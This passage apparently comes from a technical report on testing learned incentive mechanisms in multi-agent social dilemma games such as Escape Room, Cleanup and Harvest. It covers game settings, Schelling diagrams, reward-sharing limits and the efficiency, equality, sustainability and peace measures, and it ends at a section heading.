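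Later versions of the game change some details. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) penalizes agents only for the lever, which leaves the highest possible total reward unchanged. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) has three levers and uses a language model as the designer.

A payment of more than 1 makes pulling the lever better than staying at the start. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, it does not make pulling the best choice regardless of what the others do. If enough others are already at the lever, a player can earn 10 at the door, and only a payment above 11 would make pulling the lever better. Payments between 1 and 2 therefore make pulling the lever worthwhile but don't determine which players do it, so the players have to settle into roles as they learn.

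### Why paying is hard to learn

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a two-player game that needs one player at the lever, written (2,1), and a three-player game that needs two, written (3,2). They ran each method 20 times. Every player could reward every other, and all players revealed their chosen moves before anyone set a reward, so rewards could depend on those moves.

LIO groups came close to the best totals of 9 and 8. LIO's decentralised version also solved both games but took longer. The payments were sensible too. Lever-pullers were paid for pulling and received almost nothing for other moves, and by the end the players who left through the door also received almost nothing. LIO also reached the best total in a (5,3) game.

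Ordinary policy-gradient learners, which could not reward each other, stayed at the start or went to a door that never opened, and their collective return was negative. Adding give-reward actions sometimes solved the problem, but the results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues also gave these actions to agents trained with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on the other agents' next update. LOLA's results also varied widely between runs.

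As the earlier lever-and-door example showed, rewarding another agent changes its habits only in later episodes. An agent with give-reward actions also loses points immediately, since a gift of 2 lowers its own score by 2. Within a single episode, every gift is therefore a pure loss, which pushes the agent to stop giving. When it later earns the 10 points at the door, the algorithm credits them to its actions at that time rather than to the earlier gifts.

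The unequal two-player version, in which the rules determine who pulls the lever, supports this explanation. The best total is again 9. When the agents could not reward each other, the one that could pull the lever learned to stand still, and the other lost a point at every step. Ordinary learners with give-reward actions also failed. LOLA succeeded in 2 of 20 runs, while LIO quickly came close to 9.

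Yang and colleagues then tested an ordinary learner that kept its incentive policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and learned only from its average score in test episodes at the end. This agent learned to give incentives, though much more slowly than LIO. An ordinary learner can apparently discover the value of giving incentives if its score covers a period long enough for the recipient to respond. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also gave this agent a simpler, faster-learning recipient to keep those periods short.

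### Central designers in larger groups

In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues moved to (5,2) and (10,5) games to test Incentive Designer. The designer scored about 26 and 40, respectively, which are the best possible scores after subtracting payments, as in the last column of the table above. In a (2,1) game, the designer paid the lever-puller slightly more than 1 for most of training and ended up paying the other player nothing.

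A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed even in a version where it could pay only 0 or 1.1 for each of the three moves, which left eight possible payment schemes at each step. The researchers had searched 128 combinations of settings for each method, so a lack of tuning does not explain the failure. Delay is one cause, and the payment threshold makes the problem worse. While payments stay below 1, nobody has a reason to pull the lever, so the door stays shut and the designer gets no sign that a higher payment would help.

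One of this designer's eight runs succeeded. That run used the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) as the search for settings, so the settings probably suited that one sequence of events. Researchers can guard against this by tuning on some seeds and reporting results on others. Mohamed and colleagues tuned on three seeds and reported results on eight new ones.

Baumann and colleagues' planner, which had worked in one-shot games, learned more slowly than Incentive Designer in the (2,1) game. It was also unstable, and the researchers stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

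Hua and colleagues' central tax planner learns by ordinary policy gradient and still solves (2,1) and (3,2), with the players opening the door in the first step. The planner taxes a percentage of each player's reward and decides how to share out the proceeds. A 30 per cent tax on the 10 points at the door, for example, could turn the lever-puller's −1 into 2. The tax planner faces the same delay as the failed designer, but that designer had every payment deducted from its own score in the same episode, whereas transfers between players do not reduce the tax planner's score. This may be why the tax planner did not learn to stop paying. Its success makes it hard to argue that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot train a designer at all, although Hua and colleagues did not test it in the larger Escape Room games.

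IQ-Flow reached 28 in (5,2) and 45 in (10,5). These figures exclude payments, so they do not show that it beat Incentive Designer, which reached 26 and 40. Guresti and colleagues also ran their own version of Incentive Designer. It too reached 28 in (5,2), but later than IQ-Flow. In (10,5) it did no better than learners without any incentives, although they used the learning rates and network sizes from the 2022 paper. The original result may well be correct, but it evidently depends on some detail beyond those settings. That is worrying in a game with three places and five steps, and a good reason to rerun a published mechanism here before relying on it in a larger world.

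### Who ends up at the lever

The highest possible total reward can still be divided very unevenly. If a designer pays just over 1 in the (5,2) game, the two lever-pullers finish barely above zero and the other three players get 10 each. The simple learners in these experiments accept this, but capable agents would presumably notice that the door cannot open without them and hold out for more. In the (2,1) game, any payment between 1 and 10 from the player at the door would leave both players better off, so the amount would depend on bargaining, which none of these experiments include.

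Mohamed and colleagues studied how the burden is divided among agents that care about one another's outcomes instead of giving each other rewards. In their (5,3) game, the best groups reached a total of 17, but the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. When each agent kept a record of past returns and valued its own gains less if it had been ahead, the agents began to share the work, but the group's total fell by about a quarter. Exactly three agents pulled the lever on the first step in only 18 per cent of episodes, which is the rate that independent choices would produce. Giving the agents better information about who had been ahead made little difference, because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Agents that could talk to each other might solve this easily.

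Players can also use payments to sabotage the group. *PIMbot* (2023) runs the two- and four-player games in a robot simulator and describes an adversarial player that sends false incentives of 50. These are larger than any reward in the game and keep the group from reaching the best result.

### What the game leaves out

Escape Room tests whether a mechanism can learn to reward a known action by a known amount. The players and the 2022 designer receive everyone's exact position, so the test doesn't depend on perception. In Cleanup, by contrast, the network has to find the waste and the apples in an image.

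The game also has no resource that slowly grows or runs down. Pulling the lever opens the door in the same step, and the best possible episode lasts a single step. The only long delay is in the recipients' learning. Harvest adds a second delay within the game, since an apple taken early in an episode may reduce the harvest hundreds of steps later.

Cooperation is also easy to recognise, because it is one of three labelled moves. The whole incentive rule can consist of three numbers: slightly more than 1 for the lever, and 0 each for the door and the start. A useful shot of the cleaning beam in Cleanup and restraint in Harvest are both harder to recognise.

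## Setting up Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest have many more settings than Escape Room. Researchers often change the settings but keep the names, so two scores from "Cleanup" can come from games with different costs, penalties and numbers of players.

### The rules of Cleanup

In the 2018 version of Cleanup by Hughes and colleagues, five players share a grid with a river in one part and an apple orchard in another. Each player sees a window of 15 by 15 tiles and can move, turn or fire a beam. Players earn reward only by eating apples, each worth 1.

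At each step, new waste has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40 per cent of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing at 40 per cent. Every episode starts with 40 per cent of the river covered, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans it.

Players clean the river by firing a cleaning beam at the waste. Firing carries no penalty, but players can't pick apples while they are at the river, so the only thing they lose by cleaning is the apples they could have picked. The other players can eat the apples that grow as a result.

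Players can also punish each other with a second beam. A hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss has no penalty. Unlike the beam in Perolat and colleagues' commons game, this one leaves its target on the map, so a player who is hit can resume eating immediately.

Fines this large can also distort the collective return. When the envious agents policed Harvest, the group lost a lot of reward to fines. In games with a fining beam, testers should therefore report the number of apples eaten as well as the collective return.

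### How waste slows the apples

As waste builds up, the probability of a new apple falls in a straight line. Write *w* for the share of the river that waste covers and *a* for the highest probability. Apples grow at full speed until waste reaches the restoration threshold *r*, and stop growing when it reaches the depletion threshold *d*. Between the two, the formula that Guo and colleagues give for SocialJax amounts to

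*P* = *a* · (*d* − *w*) / (*d* − *r*).

Yang and colleagues list the same settings for the two maps on which they tested LIO. On both maps, *r* is 0. The 7×7 map has *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, and the 10×10 map has *a* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.4. With waste on 30 per cent of the river, the probabilities are

- small map: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.25
- large map: 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.075

If every empty spot in the orchard gets this chance at every step, an apple takes 4 steps on average to grow back on the small map and about 13 on the large one. Apples grow more slowly still in the five-player game, where the highest probability is 0.125. The same amount of waste there gives a probability of about 0.03, so an apple takes 32 steps on average. To reach a probability of 0.25 on the large map, players would have to keep waste below 7 per cent.

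That last figure corrects a misprint. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues give the probability as 0.125*x*, where *x* measures how close the river is to saturation. Apples would then grow fastest in the dirtiest water, which contradicts the main text, so the intended formula is presumably 0.125(1 − *x*). Guo and colleagues make a similar mistake in describing the depletion threshold as the lower of the two, which would also reverse the rule. Anyone building the game can check for this error by confirming that no apples grow when the river is full of waste and that they do grow when it is clean.

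The river probably starts dirty, with new waste appearing only after step 50. Guo and colleagues write that it stays uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, but then selfish players could eat freely at the start, and in their experiments such players earned almost nothing. The river's starting state is worth checking in the code, because a clean start would give players apples before anyone had cooperated.

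### The rules of Harvest

Harvest has no river, and players only eat apples and fire the beam. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The chance that an apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two tiles, and it is zero if none do.

A plus-shaped patch of five apple spots, far from any others, shows how much this rule rewards restraint. Each spot is within two tiles of the other four. If players eat the patch down to *k* apples and then pick each new apple as soon as it appears, 5 − *k* spots are empty, and the patch yields on average (5 − *k*) times the growth probability at each step. The table gives the expected yield over 1,000 steps under the growth probabilities of the 2018 game and of SocialJax.

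| Apples left standing | Growth probability, 2018 | Yield, 2018 | Growth probability, SocialJax | Yield, SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.025 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eating the whole patch at once yields five apples and none afterwards. The best policy in both versions is to leave three apples standing. Leaving one is much better than leaving none in the 2018 game, but in SocialJax it adds only about four apples over a whole episode, and the one left standing goes uneaten. An incentive mechanism that learned only to protect the last apple would therefore miss most of the possible harvest. The mechanism needs to respond to the number of apples around each spot before the patch looks empty.

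Real maps are more complicated because patches lie close together. In the 2018 map, some apples link one patch to another, and Hughes and colleagues note that a sustainable group has to leave these apples and pick from the denser areas. A player who leaves an apple also can't be sure that the next player will leave it.

### One name for several games

The table compares four versions of Cleanup. The 2026 version comes from *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the study with policies written by language models.

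| | 2018 original | LIO (2020) | SocialJax (2025) | Ten-player version (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Map and view | 15×15 window | 7×7 or 10×10 map, all visible | 11×11 window | Large map, all visible |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 (stated for Harvest) | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of firing the cleaning beam | 0 | 0 | None stated | 1 |
| Punishment | Costs 1, fines the target 50 | None | None described for Cleanup; in Harvest, a hit makes the target respawn | Costs 1, fines the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps |

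The penalty for cleaning changes how large an incentive must be. In LIO's version, a reward of 0.5 per shot could persuade a player to clean while apples are scarce. In the ten-player version, the same reward would leave the cleaner with a net loss of 0.5 per shot, even before counting the apples it missed. The penalty also reduces the collective return, so a group can lower its score by cleaning too much, whereas extra cleaning without a penalty wastes only time.

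The ten-player version also seems to start with apples on the map. One of its baselines is a scripted player that always heads for the nearest apple and never cleans. This script would have earned nothing in the 2018 game, but a group of players using it in the ten-player version earned 0.10 per step, or about 100 apples per episode, and picked them at around step 16 on average.

Punishment gives players another way to influence each other. If cooperation rises in a game with both learned payments and a fining beam, the tester has to find out which caused it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by disabling the beam.

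### Which settings make cooperation easier to find

Cleanup is much easier to solve with only two players. In LIO's version, one cleaner is enough, and the other player eats the apples, so it gains by rewarding the cleaner. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that apples grow only if at least three of the seven players cooperate, so a player that tries cleaning alone gets no apples.

Larger groups also have to settle who rewards the cleaners. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested LIO in Cleanup with different numbers of players. With three players, the agents learned to cooperate within 2 million steps, but LIO was less effective in larger groups. They attribute such failures to a second-order social dilemma, meaning a dilemma over who takes on the burden of solving the original one. Every apple-eater benefits when somebody rewards the cleaners,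 but each does better if somebody else gives the reward.

To fix this, Dong and colleagues train players that behave alike to give similar incentives, so that all the apple-eaters reward the cleaners. In a five-player group, this produced a stable split of three eaters and two cleaners. Their explanation fits this method well, because giving an incentive lowers the giver's own reward by a tenth of the incentive's value. It is less convincing for LIO with the tiny cost coefficient that Yang and colleagues used in Cleanup, because a player then gains almost nothing by leaving the incentives to others. The difficulty of working out which of many incentives helped may matter as much.

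Short episodes make it easier for agents to connect cleaning with its results. LIO and the SocialJax learners both discount later rewards by 1 per cent per step. A reward 50 steps away, the full length of a LIO episode, counts for about 0.61 of its value. A reward 500 steps away, half the length of a SocialJax episode, counts for less than 0.01. This discounting is a particular problem in Harvest because of its long delays.

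Yang and colleagues argue that one of their changes makes Cleanup harder. Their players can't turn and always face upwards, so they have to go to the river side of the map to clean. In a version with turning, a player could stay among the apples and fire towards the river. The change makes cleaning harder, but it also leaves players with fewer actions to try. They can also see the whole map and face no punishment, so this version is probably easier overall than the 2018 game.

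Another way to help learners is to reward useful steps directly. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) does this in a cooking game where all players share the reward for a finished dish. Players acting at random almost never complete the recipe, so small rewards for parts of it help them discover a task they all benefit from.

In Cleanup, a bonus for cleaning also weakens the dilemma, because it rewards the act that the incentive mechanism is supposed to encourage. While the river is too dirty for apples to grow, even a tiny bonus makes cleaning better than waiting if cleaning carries no penalty. The bonus gets the first apples growing, which is the hardest step for a mechanism to achieve. A fair test would give the same bonus to the comparison group without the mechanism and leave it out of the collective return.

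A bonus does not guarantee success, however. The ten-player study in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* included a simple reinforcement learner that stored its estimates in a table of 11,664 situations. It trained on an equal mix of its own reward and the group's average, plus a bonus for cleaning. After 1,000 episodes, the group still lost 0.16 per step, which was worse than the script that never cleaned. The penalty for every shot and the learner's simplicity probably both contributed, so the result is weak evidence of how a bonus would work with stronger learners or with cleaning that carries no penalty.

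In Harvest, walls make cooperation easier. SocialJax has an open map and two versions with apple patches in separate rooms, whose entrances players can guard. Guo and colleagues trained groups whose members passed part of their reward to one another, and looked for the least sharing that brought a group within 5 per cent of its best return. Each player had to value another's apple as much as its own on the open map, but only three-quarters as much in the versions with rooms. Reports of Harvest results should therefore name the map used.

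### Which software to use

DeepMind did not release the code for the early games, so Eugene Vinitsky, Natasha Jaques and colleagues wrote an open-source version of Cleanup and Harvest in 2019. Yang and colleagues built LIO's Cleanup on a version of this code. The maintainers mark the code as deprecated and strongly recommend Melting Pot instead, according to the project notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. The old code is still the natural choice for repeating the LIO experiments, with the changes that Yang and colleagues list. Its test files are worth reading because they make many of the less obvious rules explicit.

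SocialJax is the more practical choice for training a new mechanism. It uses JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing on graphics chips, and its code is public. Guo and colleagues compared it with the publicly available training code for Melting Pot on one Nvidia A100 graphics chip and 14 processor cores. SocialJax was about 50 to 140 times faster in Cleanup and 50 to 400 times faster in the Coin Game. A billion steps of the Coin Game took less than 3 hours in SocialJax. The Melting Pot times, extrapolated from measured speeds, were about 150 hours for the faster of two set-ups and 1,300 hours for the slower. An appendix gives a wider range of 30 to 800 times for the overall speedup.

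SocialJax is fast mainly because it runs many copies of a game at once. With players acting at random, a single SocialJax copy of Cleanup runs at 1,100 steps per second, compared with 2,700 for the original, but 4,096 copies together reach 610,000. At that rate, the 300 million steps that Guo and colleagues use to train players in Cleanup would take about 8 minutes to simulate, compared with 31 hours on one copy of the original. Learning takes additional time in both cases. SocialJax comes with several training methods, including reward exchange, but no learned incentive mechanism, so a tester has to add one and allow for the computation needed to train it.

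SocialJax runs faster than Melting Pot, but it also changes what players see. Melting Pot normally gives players an 88 by 88 pixel image, while SocialJax gives them an 11 by 11 grid of numbers that already identify each object, so they don't have to learn what an apple looks like. The maps differ as well, so scores from the two suites are not directly comparable, and a mechanism trained in SocialJax would need adapting before it could run in Melting Pot's scenarios.

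## Checking that the game is a dilemma

Selfish agents may do badly in a game because their interests conflict with the group's, or because they have failed to find a strategy that would earn them more reward. In the second case, an incentive mechanism can raise the collective return by guiding them to that strategy, but better learners would find it without the mechanism.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) reports such a case in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game from Melting Pot. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 0.4 to each of the five players, so eating red looks like the selfish choice. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and a player who eats green gains again when the others eat the new ones. Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate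 almost nothing but red and got little reward. Agents that trained alone first, and then with more and more partners, learned to eat green, although each still trained only on its own reward. A mechanism that rewarded eating green mushrooms would appear to succeed with the first agents, but the second would already eat green without it.

Whether a game is a dilemma can also depend on the number of players. When Willis and colleagues used the same gradual training in Melting Pot's version of Harvest, groups of two to four did well in every run, but returns collapsed with five or more. An incentive mechanism would have had little to fix in the smaller groups. Testers therefore have to check the exact version they use, including its map and group size.

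### The three conditions

The usual check comes from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose each of *N* players follows either a cooperating or a defecting policy for a whole episode. Write *C*(*x*) for the average return of a cooperator when *x* of the other players cooperate, and *D*(*x*) for that of a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect: *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0).
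2. A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors: *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0).
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating, *D*(*x*) > *C*(*x*), when few others cooperate, when many do, or both.

Hughes and colleagues call the third condition "fear" when it holds for small *x*, because a player defects to avoid being exploited. They call it "greed" when it holds for large *x*, because a player defects to exploit the others.

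Two-player games show the difference. The payoffs below are those of Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*.

| Game | *C*(0) | *D*(0) | *C*(1) | *D*(1) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Fear and greed |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fear |

In stag hunt, two players who already cooperate have no reason to stop, so a mechanism needs to provide incentives only until both cooperate. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, each player would gain by defecting as soon as the incentives stopped.

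### Drawing and reading the diagram

A Schelling diagram plots *C*(*x*) and *D*(*x*) against the number of other cooperators. Fear is present if the defection curve is above the cooperation curve on the left, and greed is present if it is above on the right. If the defection curve is higher everywhere, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. If the curves cross, there may be an equilibrium where some players cooperate and others defect, or two equilibria, one where everyone defects and one where everyone cooperates.

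Many diagrams add a third curve for the group's average return, which shows how many cooperators would be best for the group. Perolat and colleagues drew such a diagram for their commons game, comparing agents that fired the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, agents that fired got higher returns regardless of how many others did not fire, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group's average return was highest when seven players did not fire.

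To draw the curves, a tester needs policies that represent cooperation and defection, but nobody can calculate the best ones for a large grid world. To obtain these policies in Harvest, Hughes and colleagues prevented the cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small group reward to encourage cooperation.

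In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues instead varied the reward that agents trained on. They trained cooperators on common reward, meaning that every agent received the group's total, and defectors on individual reward. They then averaged the returns of cooperators and defectors over 30 episodes.

Restricting agents makes it clear what cooperation means, but the researcher has to know in advance which actions are cooperative. Training lets the agents find their own way of cooperating, which may differ from defection in unexpected ways. When Willis and colleagues trained cooperators and defectors for Cleanup, even the defectors tended to clean the river. The cooperators typically just started cleaning at a lower level of pollution.

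### Greed in Cleanup, fear in Harvest

The SocialJax diagram for Cleanup shows greed, meaning that once enough others are cleaning, a player earns more by collecting apples than by joining them. Apples grow only if at least three players clean, so a player with exactly two others cleaning gets nothing by defecting and has a reason to become the third. A mechanism therefore has to get several players cleaning before any of them benefits from apples, and then keep enough of them cleaning.

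Guo and colleagues found fear in the open version of Harvest, where a player does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate, but by defecting if some of them defect. A single defector severely reduces the others' returns because it tends to take the last apple in a patch. Cooperators lose even more by holding back while the defector eats. In the version with two closed rooms, a single defector can't do severe damage because after stripping one room it must find the entrance to the other.

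Other diagrams suggest that Harvest involves greed as well as fear, so a mechanism may not be able to establish restraint and then withdraw. Willis and colleagues found that defectors in the Melting Pot version earned a higher score however many others cooperated, which means greed was present. In the 2026 OpenSocialJax study, Guo and colleagues found the same in their version of Harvest, and greed without fear in their version of Cleanup. They had GPT-6-Luna play both roles and changed only one item in its instructions, which told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. They ran three seeds for each mix of roles.

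These studies used different maps and different policies, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their disagreement. A tester should assume that payments in Harvest will have to continue unless a diagram for that exact version shows otherwise.

### Escape Room by hand

Escape Room's payoffs are simple enough that the conditions can be checked without training any agents. The calculation below is new to this report. It assumes that there are three players, two of whom must pull the lever to open the door, and that each player repeats one fixed choice. The table gives a player's reward per step.

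| Others at the lever | Pull the lever | Go to the door | Stay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

If pulling the lever counts as cooperation, the first condition fails. When everyone pulls, each player gets −1, because the door is open but nobody is there to leave. That is worse than everyone staying at the start, where each gets 0, and no better than everyone going to a door that stays shut, where each also gets −1. The second condition fails as well, because a player who pulls the lever gets −1 whatever the others do.

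With these roles, Escape Room looks more like a volunteer's dilemma, in which the group needs some players to take on a burden but gains nothing if everybody does. It is harsher than the version Willis and colleagues describe, in which a player whose help is decisive ends up with 0 instead of −1. In Escape Room, a player whose pull opens the door still loses 1.

The verdict changes if cooperation means taking turns. Suppose that in each episode one player goes to the door while the other two pull, and that the door turn rotates. A defector takes its turns at the door but stays at the start when it should pull. Counting one step per episode:

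- If all three cooperate, each averages (10 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 2.7.
- If all three defect, each averages −1/3, since the player at the shut door loses 1.
- A lone cooperator gets −1.
- A lone defector averages 10/3, or about 3.3.

All three conditions now hold, and both fear and greed are present. But in Yang and colleagues' recorded runs, the agents settled into lasting roles. For agents that learn this way, Escape Room tests whether incentives can produce a division of labour more than whether they can make everyone cooperate.

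Willis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a game is a social dilemma only if each additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff, whatever the others do. Hughes and colleagues' conditions also admit games in which the total is highest when some players defect. Willis and colleagues regard these as a mixture of a social dilemma and a coordination problem, since the players must also settle who will cooperate. The distinction is useful when a mechanism fails, because a payment may be large enough to make cooperation worthwhile and still leave too many or too few players cooperating.

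### The choice of policies

The turn-taking example shows the main weakness of Schelling diagrams. A diagram compares only the policies the researcher chose, and other policies can give a different answer about whether the same game is a dilemma. Hughes and colleagues wrote that their diagrams "prove" the games are social dilemmas. This is correct under their definition, which applies to a game together with two sets of policies. The diagrams do not show that a more capable agent would face the same choice.

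The result also depends on how long the agents have trained. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams of the same two groups, agents that fired the beam and agents that did not, at different points in training. After 500 episodes, each player who stopped firing lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five players were not firing, each additional player who stopped helped those who still fired and hurt those who did not. They also drew diagrams for fast and slow agents, for large and small networks, and for agents that gave more or less weight to later rewards. Any of these pairs produces two curves, but few of the pairs correspond to cooperation and defection.

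Another problem is that policies trained on individual reward show only what the learning algorithm happened to find. In the mushroom game, the "defectors" were agents that had failed to discover what was good for them. One way to catch this is to place a cooperating policy in a group of cooperators and continue training it on its own reward alone. If it keeps cooperating, greed is probably absent. Running the same test in a group of defectors would check for fear. The gradual training that Willis and colleagues used also helps, because agents learn how the game works before they have to deal with six partners.

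### How much sharing a dilemma needs

Willis and colleagues also developed a measure that does not require choosing the two policies in advance. It uses reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The measure is the largest *s* that still resolves the dilemma, which they define as making cooperation each player's best choice whatever the others do.

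In the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, a defector gains 1 and costs the other player 3. After the exchange, defecting changes its reward by

*s* · 1 − (1 − *s*) · 3.

This is negative when *s* is below 3/4, so each player has to give away more than a quarter of its reward. For chicken and stag hunt, the limit is 2/3. The limit falls as groups grow. If a cooperator in a group of *n* gives up 1 and the others share a benefit of 3, the limit is 3/(*n* + 2), which is 1/3 for seven players.

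Grid worlds are too complicated for this calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the limit by training agents. They started with groups of seven selfish agents that had already learned the game and lowered the share each agent kept in stages. Each stage had 18 million steps of training, and there were five runs in all. Their estimate was the largest share at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best.

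| Game | Estimated limit | Collective return just above the limit | Collective return at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 | 540 |
| Cleanup | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,173 | 4,613 |

At the lower figures, an agent values another's apple about 40 per cent as much as its own in Harvest, and half as much in Cleanup. The Harvest estimate is firmer because returns nearly doubled at the limit. In Cleanup the improvement was small, and the estimate would have been one step higher with the common significance threshold of 0.05 instead of the study's 0.1. The test is also demanding because the agents start with selfish habits. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no habits of playing against others, learned to cooperate at a slightly larger share, though more slowly.

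In the mushroom game, sharing rewards slightly lowered the collective return. From that result alone, a tester would have reason to suspect that selfish interests were not what limited the group's return.

The limit describes the game and is not a target for incentive payments. A mechanism that can choose whom to pay may need to move much less reward. Willis and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player's cooperation helps only one other. If players share equally with everyone, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards and still resolve the dilemma. If each gives only to the player whose cooperation helps it, they can keep 3/4.

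### Redrawing the diagram with incentives

Once a mechanism has been trained, a second diagram can show whether it removed the dilemma. Hughes and colleagues did this on paper for guilt, the dislike of being ahead of others. In the short term, suppose a cooperator gets *c* and a defector gets a larger amount *d*. If *x* of *N* players cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (*d* − *c*)*x*/*N*. Guilt of strength *g* then lowers its payoff to

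*d* − *g*(*d* − *c*)*x*/*N*.

Defecting becomes the worse choice once *x*/*N* exceeds 1/*g*. With *g* = 2, that happens when more than half the group cooperates. Guilt therefore removes greed but not fear, and it works only if enough agents start to cooperate for some other reason. Hughes and colleagues argue that enough agents cooperate early in Cleanup but not in Harvest, which would explain why guilt helped much more in Cleanup.

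To test a learned mechanism, the tester freezes the incentive rule and runs the same cooperators and defectors together in every mix. Each player's score is its game reward plus the incentives it receives, minus any it gives. If the cooperation curve is now above the defection curve everywhere, the mechanism has removed the dilemma for these policies.

A high collective return can't replace this check. Suppose a mechanism in the prisoner's dilemma adds 1.5 to the reward for cooperating, but only when the other player also cooperates. *C*(1) rises from 3 to 4.5, above the 4 for defecting, while *C*(0) stays at 0, below the 1 for defecting. Two players who already cooperate will continue and get the highest possible collective return, but if two new players start out defecting, neither will gain by switching alone. The mechanism has turned the game into a stag hunt, which the redrawn diagram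 would show.

But the old defectors learned to play without incentives, so they have never tried to exploit mistaken rewards, such as those LIO sometimes gave for missed shots in Cleanup. The tester should train new selfish agents under the frozen mechanism and add their returns to the diagram. If these agents get higher returns than the cooperators while the river stays dirty, the mechanism has replaced one way of defecting with another.

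## Measuring cooperation

Testers usually look first at the collective return of a group trained under an incentive mechanism, but groups can reach the same return in very different ways. In Cleanup, two players might take turns cleaning the river, or one might clean all the time while the other eats every apple.

To tell such groups apart, Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures with their 2017 commons game: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Studies from 2026 still use them, though with slightly different formulas.

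### The four measures

In an invented episode of Cleanup with two players and 50 steps, as in LIO's version, one player cleans throughout and earns 0. The other eats its first apple at step 12 and another at every second step up to step 50, earning 20. In the formulas below, *R*ᵢ is player *i*'s return, *N* is the number of players and *T* is the number of steps.

Efficiency is the group's total return per step:

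*U* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ / *T*.

The pair has an efficiency of 20/50 = 0.4.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

*E* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ).

The double sum counts the gap of 20 between the two players twice, so equality is 1 − 40/(2 · 2 · 20) = 0.5. If no player has a negative return, the lowest possible value is 1/*N*, which occurs when one player earns everything. This minimum is 0.5 for two players, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces *N* in the denominator with *N* − 1, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 for groups of any size, and the cleaner and the harvester score 0.

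Sustainability is the average step at which players collect their rewards:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *t*ᵢ,

where *t*ᵢ is the average step at which player *i* receives a positive reward. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while a group that strips the map in the first half of the episode scores about 250 or less.

In the example, the harvester's average is step 31. The cleaner never receives a positive reward, so its *t*ᵢ is undefined. Sustainability is 31 if the cleaner is left out and 15.5 if its *t*ᵢ is counted as 0, so a study of a game with full-time cleaners should state which method it used. A slow start can also raise the score in Cleanup. The harvester would average 25.5 if it ate steadily from the first step, but it averages 31 because the apples arrived late.

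Peace is the average number of players who are in the game and not timed out:

*P* = *N* − (total steps that players spend timed out) / *T*.

In the 2017 commons game, a hit removes a player for 25 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025 in a 1,000-step episode. The pair in the example has a peace score of 2 because LIO's version has no beam that removes players. Peace is also uninformative in the Cleanup and Harvest games of Hughes and colleagues, where the beam fines its target but leaves it on the map. Peace would stay at its maximum there even if players fined each other at every step, so a tester should count the hits instead.

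### Efficiency on different scales

Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides the total return by the number of steps. Altmann and colleagues use the total itself. *OpenSocialJax* reports the average return per player, and Melting Pot also scores groups per player. An episode with two players, 50 steps and a total return of 20 would therefore score 0.4 by Perolat and colleagues' formula, 20 by Altmann and colleagues' measure and 10 by the per-player average.

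Converting between these scales requires the number of players and steps. In a ten-player game of 1,000 steps, an efficiency of 3.2 corresponds to a collective return of 3,200, or 320 per player. None of these versions discounts later rewards, although the learners usually do.

Altmann and colleagues changed the size of the rewards during training but computed all four measures from the original rewards. Otherwise, doubling the reward for an apple would have doubled the efficiency score even if the agents had played the same way. Rewards given as incentives create a similar problem.

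### When equality misleads

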